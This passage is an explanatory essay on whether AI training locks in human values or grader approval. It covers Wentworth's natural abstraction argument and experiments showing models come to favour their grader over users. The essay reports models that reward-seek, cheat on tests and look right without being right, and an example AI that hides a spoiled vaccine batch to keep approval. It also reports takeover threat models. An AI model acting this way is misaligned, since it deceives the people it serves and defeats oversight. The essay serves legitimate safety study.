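The phrase "human values" is also ambiguous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Wentworth's post, separates two meanings. The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. Byrnes doubts that this is a natural concept, since he wouldn't recognize it even after seeing ten examples. The second is whatever people mean when they use the words. A network trained on text will learn this second meaning whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but the meaning is full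 of contradictions. Byrnes would not want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term, because he would expect it to produce displays of virtue and do little to improve the world.

### What people value and how they value it

Wentworth later distinguished the inputs to human values from the values themselves, and said that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction. He is fairly confident that the inputs, such as trees and other people, are natural concepts. He is much less confident that the values are, because they vary between cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree.

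Shared concepts would not by themselves narrow the set to the intended goal. Suppose a person's goal is $U(\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_n)$, where each $\Lambda_i$ is a concept that she shares with the network. Sharing these concepts makes her goal expressible, but training still has to determine the function $U$. With ten yes/no concepts, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds of situation. If she labels 100 of them and $U$ can be any rule, the other 924 remain open, just as two labels left 64 goals open in the game with coins. A few examples can settle many cases only if her values have some structure.

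De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that shared concepts would narrow the goals that training leaves open to the intended one. The paper starts from the *value generalization problem*, which is that people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can reveal. Someone who has never met a scorpion has never shown that she doesn't want one in her bedroom. Statistics can predict which songs she will like, because many other people have listened to similar songs, but they are little help with a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. An AI that can affect more outcomes has to infer more of these unrevealed preferences.

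Yet people fill such gaps easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is sure that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The explanation is that people value most things for what they expect those things to lead to. Let $r(o)$ be the value a person places on an outcome $o$ for its own sake, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the further outcomes that it might affect. Then

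$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(E[V_i\mid o]-E[V_i\mid \text{not } o]\Big)$$

where $E[V_i\mid o]$ is the value she expects from $x_i$ happening or not happening, by her own beliefs, if $o$ occurs.

The paper's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. An AI that knew how much she minds flu and what she believes about the vaccine could work this out without ever seeing her get vaccinated. It could also infer her dislike of flu from her vaccination. De Font-Reaulx points out that a plain utility function can't support either inference, because it records how much she values each outcome but not why.

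Reasoning backwards is less secure than reasoning forwards. Miriam might have wanted to please her doctor, which could also make the vaccination worth 6. The two explanations differ about what she would want from a doctor who disliked vaccines. The structure replaces a separate value for every outcome with a list of basic values and a model of her beliefs, but it doesn't determine how long the list is or what belongs on it. Large catastrophes are the easiest case, because they would damage nearly everything on any plausible list. Harder cases include values that depend on a mistake, such as when someone smokes because he thinks it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

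The paper also assumes that the AI aims to maximize whatever values it infers. The structure of values could therefore help a network learn what people want, which supports Wentworth's first premise, but it would not cause the network to adopt the same goals.

### How much data shared concepts save

Suppose two people have no language in common, and one of them points at two power outlets. The other will conclude that she means power outlets, although "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver" fits just as well. Byrnes uses this example to show that people who share a concept can convey it with a couple of examples instead of many. He adds that such concepts depend on the learner's built-in biases as well as on the world, and that some concepts are more natural than others. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it almost never comes to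 mind.

A goal takes much longer to specify when the learner lacks the right concept. For example, a learner with no concept of a human might start with "featherless biped" and then need further examples to exclude plucked chickens.

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematical theory of learning, restated Wentworth's argument in a form that doesn't depend on neural networks. A learner sees many observations but only occasionally receives a label. If the rule that determines the labels is complicated to state in terms of raw observations, learning it directly takes many labels, but far fewer are enough if the rule is short when stated using the model the learner has already built to predict its observations. Kosoy is confident that someone could prove a precise version of this, and Wentworth agreed with her reading.

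The earlier bound for short hypotheses suggests how much shared concepts could reduce the data needed. Suppose the designers want less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that some goal no longer than the intended one fits all their examples but is wrong on more than 1% of cases. If the intended goal takes 10,000 bits to state over raw observations, they need about 690,000 examples. If it takes 20 bits over concepts the network has already learned, they need about 2,100. Both lengths are invented, but the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the length, so any large reduction in length greatly reduces the data needed.

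Kosoy also stresses that even with this saving, the learner needs some data. It still has to assume something about how the labels relate to people's values, and a wrong assumption can lead it to a badly wrong goal. More examples of the same kind can't rule out a rival goal that agrees with the intended one on all such cases. If the network already has a concept for that rival too, the rival is just as short to describe as the intended goal.

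### The window

Feedback is an imperfect measure of what people value, however it is collected. A learner with enough good data will therefore do better by modelling how people produced the feedback, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes instead for data noisy enough to fit both people's values and the process that produced the feedback, so that the learner may settle on whichever concept is easier to use. The data would still have to be good enough to point to people's values, and he warned that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

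To see what the window depends on, suppose a learner chooses the goal with the smallest total length, including 5 bits for each label the goal doesn't match, as in the earlier example with unfamiliar levels. Human raters supply the labels and make predictable mistakes on 1% of cases.

| Goal | Length | Labels it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people smiling | 5 bits | 20% |
| Do what people value | 20 bits | 1% |
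| Do what the raters will approve | 220 bits | None |

With fewer than 16 labels, "keep people smiling" has the smallest total. From 16 labels up to 4,000, "do what people value" does. Beyond 4,000, modelling the raters takes more off the total than it adds, so the learner switches to the goal of getting their approval.

Random errors in the labels would weaken the evidence from each mismatch. If a mismatch counted for half a bit instead of 5 bits, the window would run from about 160 labels to 40,000. Noise therefore makes the window both open and close later, but a developer who keeps adding feedback will still eventually leave it.

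The length of the rival goal matters more. The table assumes that the learner must build its model of the raters almost from scratch. If it has already learned a concept of what people approve of by predicting them, the third goal might take only 25 bits, and the window would close at 100 labels. At 20 bits, the first predictable mistake by a rater would favour approval. The early training that was supposed to make people's values easier to specify can therefore close the window by making approval easier to specify too.

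Wentworth expected most training objectives to fail even sooner, because they measure what people want so poorly that a little data exposes the difference. He thought trial and error might help, with developers trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seemed to do roughly what people wanted. But this selects systems for how they seem, so the same problem recurs when developers choose which systems to keep. He named deception as the main way the path would fail, and he counted as deception any case where training had shaped a system to look right, whether or not the system intended to deceive.

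### Approval is a shared concept too

A commenter argued to Wentworth that a network that predicts people extremely well will have concepts for what people say about their values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the feedback consists of what people say, those concepts will fit it better than values do, and the more of them there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best. Wentworth agreed and said this was exactly why he expected the path to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and that he had based his 10 to 20% estimate on it. When asked later whether he had changed the estimate, he said it still felt about right.

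The commenter also suggested temporarily removing the concepts based on what people say, so that the learner would have to use its concept of values, but was not very hopeful that this would work. Developers would first have to tell the two kinds of concept apart inside the network, which is as hard as telling the direct translator from the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

For a language model in reinforcement learning, the closest rival to the intended goal is its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues call the grader, the user and the developer "natural abstractions" that any capably trained model has strong reason to represent, because the model converses with the user, the grader assigns its reward, and the developer trains it. Their method relies on this, since documents about "the grader" can change a model's behavior only if the model has a matching concept. If they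 are right, the training that gives a model the concept of serving its user also gives it the concept of satisfying its grader.

They cite Anthropic's findings that models have this concept and use it. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

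### Do models come to prefer the grader?

After the test with broken promises, Højmark and colleagues also describe a larger experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents again came in two opposite versions. For example, the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double in one version, and the reverse was true in the other.

The documents need to contrast the two parties. When the researchers first tried documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model might then write in the grader's preferred style only to please the user.

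They applied this to four checkpoints from the same run of o3, using three features of style and 14 coding tests. As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of the other parties against each other. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

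The effect rose clearly on short programming problems and on the broken-promises task, but the evidence was mixed on two other tests. Later checkpoints might just absorb the documents better, but the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The method made one notable error. A model deliberately trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

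Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. On one feature of style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the preference for the grader. This was one person's project during a training course, so it can't rule out a weak effect. But it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces the o3 result. The two models differ in too many ways to identify why their results differ.

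The experiments also don't show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. In the second case, the model's actual goal could be something other than approval that fits the training equally well.

### More varied training may favour approval

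Varied training removes many proxy goals, but a model that correctly anticipates what its grader will reward still scores well, and variety may even favour such a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

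To see why, suppose a training run consists of 1,000 attempts. If they are split equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn reward. If they are split among 100 kinds, the trick has only 10 chances. A habit of working out what the grader will reward has 1,000 chances in both cases, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

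A habit of working out what the user wants also has 1,000 chances to be rewarded. Variety in training therefore makes narrow proxies such as "run to the right" less likely, which helps the intended goal, but it doesn't favour the user's wishes over the grader's. That depends on the attempts where the two differ, and in those attempts the reward goes to whatever the grader approves.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures selection of this kind inside a network, with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be the strength of a trait in each attempt, and let $w$ be the weight that training gives the attempt, scaled to average 1. The average strength of the trait then changes by

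$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E[w\,\Delta z]$$

The first term is selection. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in attempts that earn more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and kept the second term at zero. They tracked internal features that initially correlated with correct answers, wrong answers or neither. A feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction in which it changed, but not the size of the change.

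The same applies to rival goals. If a model serves the user and wins approval in 60 of 100 attempts, does neither in 30, and wins approval without serving the user in 10, then serving the user has a correlation of 0.80 with reward and winning approval has a correlation of 1. Selection would at first strengthen both traits, which is consistent with a model becoming more helpful and more attentive to its grader at the same time.

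### Being within reach may not be enough

A concept that the network can easily use starts with an advantage, but later training can remove that advantage. Developers usually shape a model into a helpful assistant before the heaviest reinforcement learning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this character may not stay stable, because the reinforcement learning can use at least as much computing as the original training on text, and its data look very different. The post describes motives as the part of a model that training determines least. It presents this as a danger but also as an opportunity, since developers might be able to influence which motives a model tries out.

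Wentworth may be right that a learner with ready-made concepts is unlikely to end up with a near miss, meaning a slightly distorted version of human values. But it could instead adopt a different ready-made concept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several similar motives about as plausible, and that their risks differ. For the designers, each of these motives would also be a near miss, because it leads to almost the same behaviour as the intended goal whenever people can check.

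Suppose an AI looks after Miriam's health and learns that her flu vaccine came from a spoiled batch. It will tell her if its goal is to promote what she values, since she wants to avoid flu, but if its goal is her approval, it will tell her only if she is likely to find out.

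## Whether alien features would widen the set

Wentworth's hope for alignment by default depends on a network having a simple internal form of what people value. Yudkowsky expects the opposite. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, he writes that such a system doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) That item is only a few lines long and doesn't mention goals. Wentworth worked out what would follow for goals in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), although he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about the concepts. The argument has four steps:

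- Systems much more capable than people will model the world with concepts foreign to ours.
- What people want will then have only a long translation into the system's terms.
- Feedback cannot fix a long translation precisely, so many slightly wrong versions will fit it too.
- These versions will come apart from the intended goal once a powerful system searches hard for whatever scores best.

For simplicity, Wentworth first assumes that no faithful translation exists, perhaps because it would be too long to fit in the system. Developers then couldn't give the system human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something else that fit that version and took fewer resources.

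He calls this an oversimplification. He thinks the more realistic case is a long translation that developers would have to get right very precisely, but he leaves the reasons for another discussion. He gives Yudkowsky's view of the concepts a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right, and considers 99% a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it is.

### From a long translation to a bad outcome

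The earlier bound for short hypotheses shows how the third step could work. Under that bound, a goal of 20 bits would take about 2,100 examples, and a translation of a million bits would take about 69 million. Even with that many examples, a goal that is wrong on just under 1% of cases could remain.

A strong search makes rare errors matter. Suppose the learned goal scores one plan in a million far too high and the rest correctly. A system that considers ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an overrated one. A system that considers ten million will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it. Scoring a plan too low usually does less harm, because the system avoids that plan.

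Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that every near miss would be a disaster. One pointed out that two people also have somewhat different concepts of helpfulness, and asked how much difference is too much. Another thought that an AI's strange version of "human" might still include what matters, just as a person uploaded to a computer could be very unlike a biological human and still be human in the ways that count. The argument includes no way to tell harmless near misses from disastrous ones.

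Feedback can also fail for reasons unrelated to foreign concepts. *AGI Ruin* lists several, including the predictable mistakes of human raters. Another is that training can correct wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits all the training cases and is wrong elsewhere.

In the comments, Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system at a chosen goal, even when the goal has a short translation. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that his hopes rested mostly on other methods.

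### Which concepts would be foreign

Yudkowsky's comment is also more moderate about the concepts than his list is. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them as well as on the environment.

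His example is "easy to understand". An AI might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, and have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Another comment explains that human values might be reflective because many of the things people care about are their own experiences, such as delight or pain, and because people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of minimizing blue in the world concerns the agent itself only if the agent is blue.

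One commenter replied that predicting people requires modeling what goes on inside them, so an AI surrounded by people would probably have explicit variables for what they value. The commenter saw little reason to expect the AI to adopt those values. Wentworth later drew a similar distinction in the comments on his post, saying that an AI might use the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans without using it as humans do.

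A concept that describes other people is enough to express a goal. A system could have the goal of sparing Miriam pain without feeling pain itself. This weakens the case that reflective concepts need a long translation, at least for systems that learn a lot about people.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers alien concepts unlikely for things people can perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It expects them in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with more useful ones. It also expects them in specialized activities. Nobody would think of the concept "pawn" without chess, and an AI could invent many such concepts for activities people have never thought of.

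The two rankings conflict on physics. Yudkowsky expects some overlap between human and AI concepts there, but an AI could keep the concept of an electron and add others that no physicist has. Neither ranking comes from measurements. Xu and colleagues compared word ratings from people and language models, and their results partly fit Yudkowsky's ranking, since the models matched people poorly on how people move when they use a thing. But the models matched people well on emotion, which should be among the most reflective concepts. Those models learned from human writing, so they may be a poor guide to systems that learn mostly by acting.

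### A system that thinks in quantum fields

In the comments, Wentworth gives an extreme example of how a system could be capable without using human concepts. Suppose an AI models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, because it simulates every particle in them, but no step of its calculation uses a concept like "person" or "company". To give it a goal about a company, someone would have to specify the company in terms of quantum fields.

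A commenter objected that such an AI could learn our concepts when it needed them, much as a physicist who knows relativity can still solve problems in ordinary mechanics. Wentworth, arguing for a view he doesn't hold, replied that the AI would have no reason to learn them. It could simulate what would happen after each sound it could play through its speaker, and choose the sound with the best result. To pass an exam, it could predict which marks the grader would make on the paper without considering what the questions mean.

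The commenter then asked why it matters whether the AI uses our concepts if it does everything just as well. The reply was that the AI would be doing "just as well" by its own understanding of its goal. If people ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept, its concepts of "company" and "accept" could differ from theirs in new situations.

Another participant connected this to feedback. While a person reviews the AI's work, the AI only has to predict what that person will do. When nobody reviews it, "would a person accept this?" no longer refers to a real event, so the AI has to use whatever stand-in it learned. That might be a pattern in the fields that matched the reviewer's reactions only while there was a reviewer. A critic replied that this is a failure to generalize and need not involve foreign concepts. The criticism is largely right, since a system with ordinary human concepts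 could also learn to predict a reviewer's reactions instead of the quality of the work.

A different objection is that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn from our books. It would have to rediscover science by slow experiments and would be bad at manipulating people, so we would have a long time to switch it off. If it did understand our science, it could probably understand our values too. This is a good objection if our concepts can't be translated into the AI's at all. It is weaker if they can be translated but only by long descriptions, because the AI could then predict what people say and want without having any of that in its goal.

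The simulation in the example would also take too much computation for anyone to run, as even the example's defenders agree. A real system has to summarize, and Wentworth's own theory predicts that good summaries will often resemble human concepts.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provided early evidence that networks use features people don't. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues started with small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each photograph very slightly so that a trained network classified it as the next kind on a fixed list, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the photographs still showed the original objects, so every label was wrong by one place on the list.

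Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these photographs alone. A person looking at the data would expect the network to learn to give every object the next name on the list, and so to misclassify ordinary photographs. It classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify objects, and the network had learned to use them. They called these patterns *non-robust features*, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

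Later work qualified the finding. Preetum Nakkiran showed the same year that some tiny alterations fool a network without containing any useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. These features may therefore depend a lot on how a network learns. Developers can also train networks to resist such alterations, and networks trained this way rely more on patterns that people can see.

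The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that sparse autoencoders had settled the matter in his favour, because most of the features they found in Claude and GPT-4 made sense to people. The GPT-4 paper's first author considered the results weak evidence either way, because even features that look interpretable usually lack an explanation that predicts exactly when they are active. The largest autoencoder also missed a lot of the model's activity. When its reconstruction replaced the real activity, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The missing part could be alien features or familiar concepts that the method failed to find.

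### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers looked for the simplest direction that was at least as strong at every step of the continuation it chose as in the ones it rejected:

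$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries makes most of them zero.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did.

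Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the grandmasters solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. There was no comparison group, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the gains are weak evidence of how much the grandmasters learned.

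One concept involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns that made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The teaching failed for another concept, which was about valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

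People can probably learn some unfamiliar concepts, but the study by Schut and colleagues can't show what share, because its filters had already removed concepts that were hard to teach even to another network. The remaining concepts also seem to be new combinations of old ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, for example by giving less weight to king safety.

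AlphaZero is also a counterexample to the simple version of the argument that alien features widen the set of goals training leaves open. It has unfamiliar concepts, but its goal was still clear because the rules of chess determine the result of every game, so training never rewarded an outcome that only resembled a win. Earlier work had also found many human chess concepts in the same network. A system can have foreign concepts alongside ours, and the foreign ones don't by themselves lengthen the description of a goal stated in our concepts.

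### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also represent a familiar concept in a disorganized way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

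The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture of a skull, and the copy looks identical. In the first network, the two sides of the skull come from the same calculation, and separate parts of the network control features like the mouth and the eyes. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The second network has no symmetry until its last layer, and changing its connections distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

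Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Better training may have unified its arithmetic or just covered more cases.

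These are a few examples from small networks and older models, and Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis. If the output of each skull network were a score, the two networks would have the same goal, because they give the same output for every input. They differ in how they respond to being changed. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point in causal terms, describing representations that are equivalent for everything observed but imply different effects of an intervention. Further training is one such intervention.

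Real training also covers only some inputs, so a concept split into several features can leave more goals open. Suppose a network has a single feature for honesty, and its goal can either reward that feature or ignore it. Examples from one kind of conversation are enough to settle which. Now suppose the network has a separate honesty feature for each of ten kinds of conversation, and its goal can reward or ignore each one. If the examples cover only seven kinds, the other three features leave $2^3 = 8$ possible goals, though a person who thinks of honesty as one thing would see no ambiguity.

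### What the foreign concepts would change

Foreign concepts don't by themselves leave more goals open, contrary to the argument's conclusion. If a goal can be any function of the code, a new code that separates the same situations leaves the same goals open, and a coarser code can leave only one goal open, a wrong one, as parity did.

A limit on description length doesn't change this, because every language has equally few short descriptions. If a system considers only goals of at most 20 bits, foreign concepts don't give it more candidates, but they may exclude the intended goal. If that goal takes 10,000 bits to express in those concepts, the limit would have to rise to 10,000 bits to include it, which would also admit an enormous number of other goals.

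Fracturing is the clearest way for unfamiliar features to add candidate goals directly, because it makes the code finer. So far, the evidence for fracturing in large models is mostly inconsistent behaviour and studies that found patchworks of narrow rules, for instance in a model trained on the board game Othello.

A long translation also changes which goal the learner prefers. In the earlier example with human raters, the learner preferred "do what people value" for a while because it took only 20 bits. Suppose it now takes 10,000 bits, while "do what the raters will approve" takes 25. The approval goal is then shorter and fits every label, so no amount of feedback from these raters would make the learner prefer the intended goal. Christiano and colleagues had the same worry about a reporter that simulates people.

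The itch-scratching task provides some evidence that a learner can find the intended goal hard to reach because it lacks the right concept, though the network was very small. Nobody has measured how long a description of human values would be in the concepts of a highly capable system, but current language models can represent many human concepts simply.

The best-supported effect is that a system can have goals that people wouldn't think to list. Agents in the colour-channel experiment used single channels of the image, while the people testing them were considering colour and shape. The classifier trained on altered photographs learned patterns in them that nobody could see. Both results could occur even if the training data fit no more goals than usual. The people checking the data had a list of candidates that left out what the network had learned.

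Such a gap is also a problem when the intended goal is short and easy to express, because designers choose tests to separate the goals on their list.
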